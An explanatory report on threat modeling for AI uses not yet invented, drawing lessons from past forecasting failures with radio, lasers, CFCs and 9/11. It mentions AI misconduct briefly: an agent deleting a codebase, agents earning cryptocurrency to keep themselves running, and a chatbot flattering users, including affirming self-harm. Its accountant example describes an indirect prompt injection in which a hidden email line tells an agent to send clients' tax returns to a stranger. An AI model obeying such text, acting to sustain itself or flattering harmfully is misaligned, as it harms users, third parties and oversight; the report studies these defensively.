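# Threat modeling for AI uses that have not been invented yet

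## What a threat model is and what it assumes about use

A threat model is a structured account of what could be harmed, by whom or what, through which steps, and under which assumptions. Threat modeling comes from software security, where engineers study a description of a system to find where it could fail or where someone could break in. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the job to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

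People do the same thing informally all the time. *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a university course text, describes a traveler who lives 150 miles from Chicago's O'Hare airport and has a Monday evening flight. The traveler plans for traffic, construction, a flat tire, bad weather and long security lines. Most of this list depends on the unstated assumption that the traveler will drive. If the traveler takes a train instead, a flat tire no longer matters, and a signal failure, which wasn't on the list, becomes the main worry.

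*Threat modeling in practice*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists assumptions among the things a threat model may record. For this report, the most important assumption about an AI system concerns its form of use, meaning who starts it, what it can access, how long it runs and who checks it. Form of use is separate from capability, which is what an AI model can do under some arrangement of tools, prompts and time. A model that can write a persuasive email has that capability whether one person requests a single email and reads it or a program requests ten thousand overnight and sends them all.

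The assumption about use is hard to get right for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads across many sectors and prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced AI in the same class because it is entering most industries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the narrower term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The developers of such a system do not know most of what other people will do with it.

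### Building one, step by step

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a well-formed scenario should name the hazard that starts it, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that might hold or fail along the way, and the final harm. Microsoft's guidance on threat modeling for AI starts earlier, with assets, the things worth protecting, which include users' safety and trust as well as data. Together, these give a chain of five parts: asset, actor or fault, pathway, safeguard, and harm.

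The words "or fault" are there because sources define threat modeling differently. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and note that other sources, such as the US standards agency NIST, also include accidents. The wider sense suits AI better, since a system that takes actions can do damage without anyone intending it.

For example, suppose an accountant who works alone uses a language model to help with her letters. The asset is her clients' tax records, which are in her files and mailbox. The actor is a stranger who wants them. He sends her what looks like a query about an invoice, with a hidden line in white type on a white background that tells any AI system reading the message to find the latest tax returns and send them to his chosen address. This can work because, as Microsoft explains, AI systems take in content and instructions as a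 single stream, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

If the model is a chatbot, the accountant pastes the email, including the hidden line, into a window and asks for a polite reply. The model has access only to the pasted text and cannot send anything, so whatever it writes goes back to her screen. The worst likely result is an odd draft, which she deletes. The pathway breaks in two places, both because of how she uses the model rather than anything in the model itself.

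If the accountant gives the same model access to her mailbox and folders and lets it run all day, it becomes an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. The stranger's email arrives at two in the morning and triggers the agent, which opens it like any other message. If the hidden line works, the agent searches the folders, attaches the returns and sends them off. The accountant finds out from her sent mail, or from a client whose identity somebody has stolen. A rule that holds mail to unknown addresses until she approves it might prevent this, as might a second program that checks each action before it happens.

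The analysis doesn't require the stranger. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete duplicate files and it deletes the only signed copy of a return. A fault replaces the actor, and the rest of the analysis stays the same.

| | Chatbot | Agent that runs all day |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action | The accountant, by typing | The accountant, a timer, or an outside event such as a stranger's email |
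| What the system can touch | The text she pastes in | Her mailbox, her files and any service she connects |
| Who sees the result before it takes effect | The accountant, every time | Nobody, unless a rule makes the agent wait for her |
| Which safeguards still work | Refusals of harmful requests, filters on text, her own reading of the reply | Refusals and filters, less reliably; her own reading, at approval points only; limits on access; automatic checks on actions |

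Products of this kind are already on sale. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time and wake for scheduled tasks, background jobs or automatic messages from other software. Most earlier agents ran only when a user wrote to them. OpenAI launched its version, called "dots", in September 2026. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that owners define what a dot may do on its own and that a separate check comes before it acts.

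It matters a good deal which steps a human checks. Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. In the same account, dots read their owners' connected apps in the background, unasked, using tools that can read but not change anything. A person therefore checks what the agent sends but not what it reads, and the stranger's hidden line gets in through the reading. One approval can also cover more than one act. Since December 2, 2026, a dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the owner approves the sign-in once and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Xcelcor also notes that OpenAI itself describes its protections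 against hidden instructions as reducing the risk without removing it.

The *Singapore Consensus* cites studies in which agents often complied with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model did as a chatbot. A team that measured refusals in a chat window and assumed the same rate for the agent would probably overestimate its safeguard, even if the measurement was accurate.

That team would have been working from a chatbot-centred threat model, which assumes that a person types a request and reads the reply before anything happens. Touzet and colleagues similarly warn that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a risk model needs a pathway to harm as well as a capability score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic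 risk, concentrate on capabilities and attend less systematically to deployment context. Microsoft's guidance sensibly tells teams to establish whether a system's actions are reactive or autonomous and where it needs human approval, but a team can do this only for an arrangement that somebody has at least designed.

### Three kinds of surprise

A threat model can miss things in different ways, and the remedies differ as well.

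A familiar form of use sometimes produces a harm that nobody was testing for. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch how far GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, would go in flattering and agreeing with people, even affirming unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm. Typing to a chatbot was already a well-known form of use. The testers hadn't asked the right question about it, and they could have found that question by studying existing conversations more closely.

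A familiar harm can also come about in a new way. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Companies were losing data long before language models existed, and engineers have long known the precautions, such as backups and tight permissions. An assessor who began with assets would have listed the codebase but not the pathway, in which a software assistant with authority to delete things does so during ordinary work. Microsoft calls such problems "familiar risks in unfamiliar forms".

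A new form of use damages a threat model most when it changes who can be harmed. While the accountant used a chatbot, her clients' records reached the model only if she pasted them in. Once an agent has access to her mailbox, its mistakes can affect everyone who has ever written to her, including people who have never used an AI system and don't know that she uses one. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. An assessor who treats "the user" as the person to protect leaves these people out, and starting from a list of assets does not help if the list covers the wrong people. The same document mentions agents that have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Such an agent may have no user, and there may be nobody to give the owner's approval that the accountant's case relies on heavily as a safeguard.

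Real incidents can combine these. The theft of the tax returns is an old harm done by a new route, and it also affects people there was no reason to include in the chatbot's threat model.

### Rare uses and uses that do not exist yet

Assessors often describe uses as "unlikely", which can mean either that a use exists but is rare or that it does not exist because nobody has yet combined the parts it requires. These two situations call for different responses.

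Microsoft observes that a behavior which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a system with global reach, which implies billions of interactions daily. It advises setting priorities by severity and investigating even unlikely behaviors. Random sampling can find rare uses if the sample is large enough. If a use makes up a share *p* of all interactions, someone who inspects *n* of them at random will encounter it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million use and three million inspected interactions, that is about 95 percent, provided the inspector recognizes the use on sight. For a use that does not exist yet, *p* is zero, so no amount of sampling will find it.

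By the same formula, an inspector who finds no instance of a use in three million interactions has shown only that the use is probably rarer than one in a million. The search cannot distinguish a very rare use from an absent one, and it cannot predict whether a new tool will make the use common next year.

Touzet and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In this scheme, a rare use is a triplet with a low likelihood, while a use that does not exist yet usually has no triplet, because nobody has written a scenario to which a likelihood could be assigned. A total taken over the remaining triplets omits that use but still looks complete.

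Existing practice does little to identify the uses a threat model leaves out. Standards ask developers to state a system's intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced AI must also consider unintended uses and "foreseeable misuses". They find that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, so coverage of even the foreseeable misuses is incomplete. Databases of past AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, favor incidents that attracted publicity, and cannot include incidents that have not happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events among the field's unsolved problems.

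A use of AI may not exist yet because the capability is missing, because it costs more than anyone will pay, or because nobody has thought of it. Anthropic writes of a "resurgence" of always-on agents in 2026, which implies that people had tried the idea before. It credits both better judgment in the latest models and falling cost. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its model Opus 5.5 cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5. A fall in price can therefore help create or revive a use without any new entry on a list of capabilities. Uses that are already possible and cheap but that nobody has thought of are harder to watch for, especially because people who know one use for a thing tend to overlook others, which psychologists call functional fixedness.

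Whether an assessor can prepare for harmful uses that do not exist yet depends largely on how many of the five parts of a threat model can be filled in without knowing the form of use. Assets and harms seem feasible, since people will value their health, savings and privacy however AI is used, though the example of the accountant's clients shows that a new form of use can change whose privacy is at stake. Pathways seem far harder to predict. Safeguards fall in between, because only some of them depend on the form of use. The accountant's habit of reading each reply protected her only while she used a chatbot, whereas a limit on which files any software may open would have worked in both cases.

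Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. There is no direct evidence about a use that does not exist yet, so preparation has to rest on the record of earlier technologies, early signs of change, deliberate experiments with new arrangements, or precautions that work whatever the use turns out to be.

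## How experts misjudged the uses of earlier technologies

People who know a new technology well have often misjudged how others would use it, even when they could see that it worked. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected examples from two centuries and tried to explain them. He was writing about economic growth, and most of his cases are benign. But someone writing a threat model has to guess how a technology will be used, much as an investor does, and faces the same difficulties.

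### Radio, the laser and the computer

Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected people to use it where they could not run a wire, chiefly between ships or from ship to shore. He expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages to known recipients. The market that developed was broadcasting, in which one station addresses a large audience. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a man who later became a leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly spoke to a mass public.

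Radio waves spread out, so anyone with a suitable receiver can pick them up. This makes radio useful for broadcasting but is a defect for private messages. Marconi understood what his invention could do, but he did not foresee broadcasting and so misjudged who would be listening. David Sarnoff, an immigrant from Russia with little schooling, did imagine radio bringing news and music into every household, and he later led RCA as it put the idea into practice.

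The laser, which produces a concentrated beam of light, had an even less promising start at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled in 1968 that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent it. The lawyers reasoned, correctly, that light waves had never been important to communications. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first to use lasers and optical fiber, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million.

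In the late 1940s, people commonly thought that a handful of computers could meet the whole world's demand, mostly for scientific calculation. Howard Aiken, who pioneered computing at Harvard, still held a version of this view in 1956. He said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one that made out bills for a department store, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered. The logic did turn out to be the same, because both jobs require storing numbers, doing arithmetic on them and choosing the next step from the result.

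### Why the uses were hard to see

Rosenberg attributes much of this misjudgment to the primitive state in which new technologies first appear. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had a 99.99 percent chance of lasting the day, the chance that all 18,000 would last would be only about 17 percent. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. He may have been roughly right about machines like ENIAC, but he failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

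In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Companies spend around 80 percent of their research and development money on improving existing products, so a judgment based on a technology's first version will soon be out of date.

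A use may also depend on a second invention. When the first lasers appeared in the early 1960s, optical fiber existed only in a crude form that could not carry telephone traffic. Bell's lawyers could have predicted the laser's use in telephony only by foreseeing that fiber would improve and that somebody would combine the two. Fiber's first significant use was in medical instruments for looking inside the body. Someone studying either invention alone could easily have missed telephony. A respected 1981 book on the telecommunications industry still did not discuss fiber.

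Many inventions have to fit into a larger system before they matter much, and people find it very hard to imagine a system that does not exist. They tend to picture the invention filling a gap in the existing system. In the 1830s and 1840s, people expected railroads to feed the canals from places where the ground was unsuitable for a canal. They expected the telephone to serve businesses as the telegraph did, and Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Rebuilding the system then takes time. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric power had to rearrange the whole plant. Only 25 percent of US factories used electricity in 1910, about three decades after the first dynamos came into use, and 75 percent did by 1930.

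Inventors also tend to start from a narrow problem. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it purely as a pump. Later improvements let it power textile mills, then railroads and ships, and eventually electricity generation. In a comment published with the paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr connects such histories to exaptation, in which a feature comes to serve a purpose it was not made for. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term in 1982. The standard biological example is feathers, which may have kept animals warm before any feathered animal flew.

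Exaptation is a problem for any assessor who begins with a product's intended use. The mine owner could have described his purpose accurately and still not have foreseen steamships. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now prescribe them for more than 20 conditions, including some unrelated to the heart. They found most of these uses after the drugs went on sale.

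Predicting a technology's uses is even harder when it spreads to another industry, because the people who build it may know little about that industry's needs. By the 1990s airlines were using computers to take reservations, train pilots and choose flight paths. Choosing flight paths also relied on weather satellites, and the two technologies together probably saved the world's airlines more than $1 billion a year in fuel. No one in 1950 could have predicted this by studying computers alone.

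Finally, someone has to notice that people want the product. Batteries, magnetic tape and earphones were all familiar when Akio Morita of Sony saw that they could be combined into a portable music player for people out walking. The Walkman took a lot of engineering, but Rosenberg considers identifying the market to be the real breakthrough. Technical success doesn't guarantee demand either. Concorde was a superb aircraft, but it lost the British and French governments billions of dollars.

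Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" may describe these experts' situation better than "uncertainty". Someone who is uncertain in the ordinary sense can list the possible outcomes and attach rough odds to them. The people deciding about early lasers and computers had no probability distribution that was even slightly informative. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, they lacked the scenarios as well as the likelihoods.

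Mokyr disagrees that the experts simply needed more imagination. In his view, people in the mid-twentieth century imagined plenty, including routine space travel and governments with total technological control over their citizens, and most of it did not happen. Assessors told to be more creative would probably list more uses, but the right ones might still be missing.

### What happens when someone counts

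A collection of failed forecasts can show that people sometimes badly misjudge how a technology will be used. Measuring how often this happens requires gathering forecasts without regard to whether they came true, and then scoring them.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. According to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), the sample contained 1,556 published predictions and covered both changes in technology and the effects of those changes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Wise found that predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change.

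An effect is not quite the same as a use. If cars lead to suburbs, driving to work is the use and the suburb is the effect. But a forecaster usually has to predict the use correctly before predicting the effect, so the finding is at least indirect evidence that uses are harder to predict than machines.

Wise also found that predictions of a continuing status quo were neither more nor less accurate than predictions of change. A threat model that assumes AI will be used in the same form as today also relies on a forecast, even though its writers may see this as declining to speculate. Wise's evidence suggests that this forecast is not especially safe.

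Technical experts did little better than anyone else. Wise reports that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise. Armstrong describes the same study as showing a small advantage for people with experience in the relevant field. He had no reason to exaggerate that advantage, since his article argues that expertise beyond a low minimum hardly improves forecasts of change. On either account, expertise helped too little to justify leaving the question of future uses to engineers.

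The best-known later test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of eight experts to judge the forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each panelist rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet but still might. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

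About 45 percent of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast in 1967 were judged to have occurred. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list alone, using a strict standard, and found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. The overall figure therefore doesn't seem to depend much on who judged the list. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of serious overconfidence. He also points out that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score.

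Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 percent were right in computers and communication, while in every other field about half or fewer were. He attributes the higher accuracy to trends already visible in 1967, as the relevant technologies became steadily more capable and cheaper.

This seems to count against Rosenberg, whose main cases include the computer and the laser. Within a few years of the first lasers, Kahn and Wiener, both outsiders, had foreseen the use in communication that Bell's patent lawyers missed. One of their four best-rated forecasts was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and another was that lasers would have many applications, including communication and cutting.

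Still, these forecasts included little about how people would use the technology. "Pervasive business use of computers", also among the best four, was correct, and would have been equally correct whether businesses used computers for payroll, airline reservations or sending fraudulent invoices. The same is true of the forecast of cheap worldwide communication. An assessor who believed both forecasts in 1967 would have known that a large change was coming, but would still have had to work out who might use the technology to harm whom.

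In 1983, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, assessed past predictions about the telephone. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) summarizes his results. He found both good and bad forecasts and had trouble saying what set the better forecasters apart, but the best forecasts came from people who considered both what the technology could do and what people would pay for. Few forecasters had analyzed the market. Most wrote about when the telephone would be available, how people might use it, what side effects it might have, how it would interact with other technologies and which social goals it might serve.

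Pool's finding fits the history of the video recorder, which American companies first thought of as equipment for television stations. Some developers in both America and Japan saw that households might want one. Rosenberg thinks the Japanese companies succeeded because they were also confident, from their manufacturing experience, that they could make it cheap enough. Pool's method helps less when nobody has thought of the use, because there is no market to analyze.

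Book and Frontani applied Pool's approach to 244 predictions about the internet, published between 1993 and 1995 in *Wired*, *The New York Times* and other popular sources. Many concerned how making information public would change democracy, global relationships and the economy, and how companies would package and sell that information. Some forecasters also expected poor privacy protection. So people do sometimes foresee a type of problem in time, even if they can't describe the services that will cause it.

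### How far to trust the famous cases

Rosenberg calls his own evidence "anecdotal" but defends it on the ground that he deliberately included many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Luc Soete, an economist who also commented on the paper, was not fully satisfied. He suspected that historians take an interest in certain technologies because their effects were so unexpected. Inventions that people went on using as their makers intended don't make good stories, so collections of such stories tend to leave them out. Soete wanted a complete list of major technologies, drawn up by a stated rule, before he would generalize.

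The objection is strong against any claim about frequency, because nobody can conclude from radio, the laser and the computer that experts misjudge most technologies. It is weaker against Rosenberg's explanations, because the laser needed fiber even if many other inventions needed no complementary technology. It is also weaker for general-purpose technologies, which spread so widely that they will almost inevitably acquire uses their makers did not plan. If AI is a general-purpose technology, as the Singapore Consensus holds, then the computer and the steam engine are fairer comparisons than a random invention. However, general-purpose technologies are easier to recognize afterwards, and many promising inventions never became one.

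Hindsight can also make forecasters look better than they were. Muehlhauser's impression, in the online post *Futurism's Track Record*, is that past futurists judged technical feasibility fairly well but showed little ability to predict social consequences or which products would catch on. One reader objects that the science fiction writer Murray Leinster described networked home computers, with something like a search engine, in a 1946 story. Another replies that magazines printed so much science fiction that a plausible match exists for almost any invention. The idea was available in 1946, but nobody had a way to tell that it deserved more attention than the thousands of others in print.

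The studies by Wise and Albright avoid the worst of the selection problem because both began with a body of predictions rather than with famous mistakes. However, published predictions are not a fair sample of what people privately expected, and Albright's 100 come from a single book. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) set out to study forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. The evidence that a machine's effects are harder to foresee than the machine itself is reasonably consistent, but it is not strong enough to support a precise error rate.

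### Why a predictable trend does not make uses predictable

Albright's result in computing could encourage people who forecast AI, because the cost and performance of AI systems also follow measurable trends. Soete similarly argued that progress in computer chips was much easier to forecast than the trial and error of drug research, because chip designers were following a fairly straightforward path toward smaller components.

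A trend of this kind can be used to estimate when a use someone already has in mind will become affordable. If the cost of a computation halves every two years, a use that requires a thousandth of today's cost will become affordable in about 20 years, since ten halvings reduce the cost by a factor of 1,024. The trend does not identify new uses, and the estimate assumes that nothing else is missing, such as a second invention or legal permission.

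The number of possible combinations makes predicting uses harder. Engineers with *n* components can combine two or more of them in 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 ways. Ten components give 1,013 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. A forecaster with a perfect price curve for every component would still not know which combinations people would want. Sony's engineers, for example, already had the batteries, tape and earphones before Morita thought of the Walkman.

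Kahn and Wiener themselves acknowledged, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that broad, long-term trends are far easier to project than complex sequences of unique events. The price of computing falls through the efforts of thousands of people, so one engineer's failure hardly affects it, but the discovery of a use may depend on a single person noticing something. Even the usual definition of technology forecasting leaves out this discovery, because it takes a technology's purpose as given. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of something "serving some useful purpose".

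In a 1968 book of forecasts, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs predicted that sending pictures and text and controlling computers remotely would become almost as universal as the telephone, but he admitted that he could not guess what this would do to the world. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore, who concluded that most of the machines predicted in the 1968 book now exist, but that most have had consequences wildly different from those anticipated.

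An assessor who plans to spot harmful uses of AI as they emerge should not count on having decades to do it. Electricity took about 40 years to raise measured productivity in factories, and Rosenberg expected computers to follow a similarly slow course. Soete distrusted the analogy and thought computers should spread faster, because the price of information processing was falling faster than the price of electricity had. AI needs even less rebuilding in some settings, since a company can add a new ability to software its customers already have.

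## Dangers that were missed and dangers that were ignored

A safety assessor who misjudges how people will use a technology may leave others exposed to a harm that nobody is guarding against. When such a harm occurs, either nobody foresaw it, or somebody did and the people who could have acted ignored the warning. Better listening can fix the second failure, but it cannot help with a danger that no one has described.

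### A gas chosen for its safety

Early refrigerators ran on gases that could poison people or catch fire. General Motors asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a gas that was non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and inexpensive, Kettering recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*. Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne made candidate compounds and tested each one's boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. They chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Du Pont began producing in 1930.

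In threat-modeling terms, the asset in this work was people near a refrigerator, and the pathways were fire and poisoning. The tests were accurate, but they left out what the gas would do after it escaped.

Joe Farman, one of the scientists who discovered the ozone hole, tells the rest of the history in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The Norwegian inventor Erik Rotheim applied for a patent on the spray can in 1926, before Midgley began his search, but nobody used spray cans on a large scale until the Second World War, when troops in the Pacific needed insecticide. American companies began mass production in 1947. Unlike refrigerators, spray cans release their gas by design. Releases of the two main CFCs totaled about 30,000 tonnes from 1930 to 1948, and 507,000 tonnes in 1970 alone. Aerosol products accounted for about half of all CFC use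 in 1974 and a larger share a decade earlier.

In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues published a survey showing that CFCs had spread around the world and that virtually all of the gas ever released was still in the air. A year later Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out where it would end up. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the ground from that same light:

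Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Farman has little doubt that a conventional risk assessment of CFCs in 1965 would have found no grounds for concern. An assessor might have noted that nobody knew what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere, but that 30 years of releases had done no apparent harm. Laboratory experiments published in 1907 and 1934 had already shown that chlorine helps break down ozone. Farman thinks an assessor would have dismissed them because ozone molecules outnumbered CFC molecules by at least 10,000 to one at the relevant altitudes. That ratio was not a good reason to dismiss the experiments, because a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

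Before 1974, then, there was no real warning to ignore. Once there was one, the response was mixed. In 1977 the United States prohibited CFCs as aerosol propellants without waiting for conclusive proof, and Canada, Norway and Sweden did much the same. European governments agreed in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols by at least 30 percent, but growing use in plastic foams soon offset the cut. Du Pont had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it denied until 1986 that such evidence existed.

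Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, call the reaction to Molina and Rowland an "immediate global response". Farman is much less impressed, and regards the early restrictions as the only clear case in the story of governments acting before the evidence was compelling. The two views are compatible, since several governments acted within three years but did not do enough. Serious negotiations did not begin until 1985, when Farman and his colleagues reported ozone loss over Antarctica far worse than any prediction. Scientists had expected to see the first effects high above the tropics, and NASA's software had flagged very low satellite readings as suspect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the end of most CFC production, in 1987.

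### Two notes from the early internet

The ARPANET was the US military-funded research network that grew into the internet. Its engineers circulated ideas in numbered notes called Requests for Comments, two of which now seem prophetic.

*The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973) listed three security weaknesses. Computer centers had relied on controlling who could enter the building and had not adjusted to users who connected from elsewhere, and many people chose passwords such as their first name or their machine's name spelled backwards. Devices called TIPs let anyone with the right telephone number dial in without giving a name, and people posted the numbers freely. Finally, many users still enjoyed the challenge of breaking into a system.

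Metcalfe was reporting current trouble more than forecasting it. Two major machines had crashed in suspicious circumstances in recent weeks, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained a powerful password on a third. The old precautions were designed for people who were physically at the computer. Once people could dial in, the network was open to what Metcalfe called "a much wider audience than is thought or intended".

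The other note, *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975), is mostly about faulty machines, though its title suggests advertising. A computer on the network could not refuse messages from a particular source, so it had to read everything to receive the messages it wanted. If another computer malfunctioned and sent a flood of messages, the recipient would waste processor time rejecting them, and the network would slow down for everyone.

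Postel suggested that each host count the unwanted messages from each source and, when the count passed a threshold, tell its IMP to refuse that source. He left open whether the list of refused sources would be kept at the receiving end, in which case the junk would still cross the network, or at the sending end, which would stop it at once.

A post on the internet trade site CircleID credits Postel with predicting blacklists and limits on sending rates. He did describe the remedy, as well as the weakness that spam would exploit, which is that recipients have to process whatever arrives. But his note mentions only hosts that misbehave or are "simply annoying", not people sending mail to sell things. Of the five parts of a threat model, Postel got the pathway and the safeguard broadly right, but he described a fault rather than a deliberate actor.

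Neither note solved the problem. Almost 24 years after Postel's, *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999), another Request for Comments, still described spam as a "monumental problem". People who received an unwanted mailing often replied to the entire list asking to be removed, which produced more unwanted mail. On newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the time, administrators had used programs that automatically canceled mass postings, but the cancellations had come to generate as much traffic as the spam, so some administrators were turning to filters. The network still has to carry junk that is filtered on arrival, a drawback Postel had noted in 1975.

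Postel hadn't warned the engineers of 1975 about spam, so it would be unfair to say they ignored him. Metcalfe's note is a better example of a warning that people could have acted on immediately. Metcalfe named the weak points, cited break-ins that had already happened, and implied fairly easy remedies, such as better passwords and asking callers to identify themselves.

### Airliners as weapons

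On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda terrorists hijacked airliners and flew them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, from the official US inquiry by the 9/11 Commission, shows that people had considered attacks of this kind for years.

In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, probably to destroy it in midair over Paris but possibly to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard of a group of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and a report the following month described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. The agencies could not corroborate either of the 1998 reports.

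Some officials did more than collect reports. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in 1998 in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials told him they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and that there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

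In two of the assessments that came closest to anticipating the September 11 attacks, officials described a similar attack and then dismissed it. In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw airline security, wrote that al Qaeda might attempt a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no opportunity to bargain for the release of imprisoned extremists. That reasoning was sound only for hijackers who wanted to bargain. Military planners at NORAD, which defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. When NORAD did plan for hijacked aircraft, it assumed that they would come from abroad, which would leave time to identify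 the target and intercept them.

The Commission argues that the government already had a method for avoiding surprise attacks, developed over decades after Pearl Harbor. It called for analysts to imagine how an attack might be launched, identify signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and set up defenses. The Commission found no evidence that anyone regularly applied this method to al Qaeda, except in work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

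An analyst who took the attackers' point of view would soon have noticed that they needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and senior CIA officials received a briefing on him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had set up the warning system to look for flight training, so these reports had no effect on it.

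Clarke told the Commission that warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands, which is a reason to doubt that one more would have helped. If the total was only 50,000, the four reports from 1994 to 1998 made up fewer than one in 10,000. Clarke also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it immediately.

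Analysts wrote down the idea of a suicide hijacking, compared it with what they believed about hijackers and ranked it low, so "ignored" is too simple a description. The failure was partly that low ranking and partly that no agency was responsible for testing aircraft defenses against such an attack.
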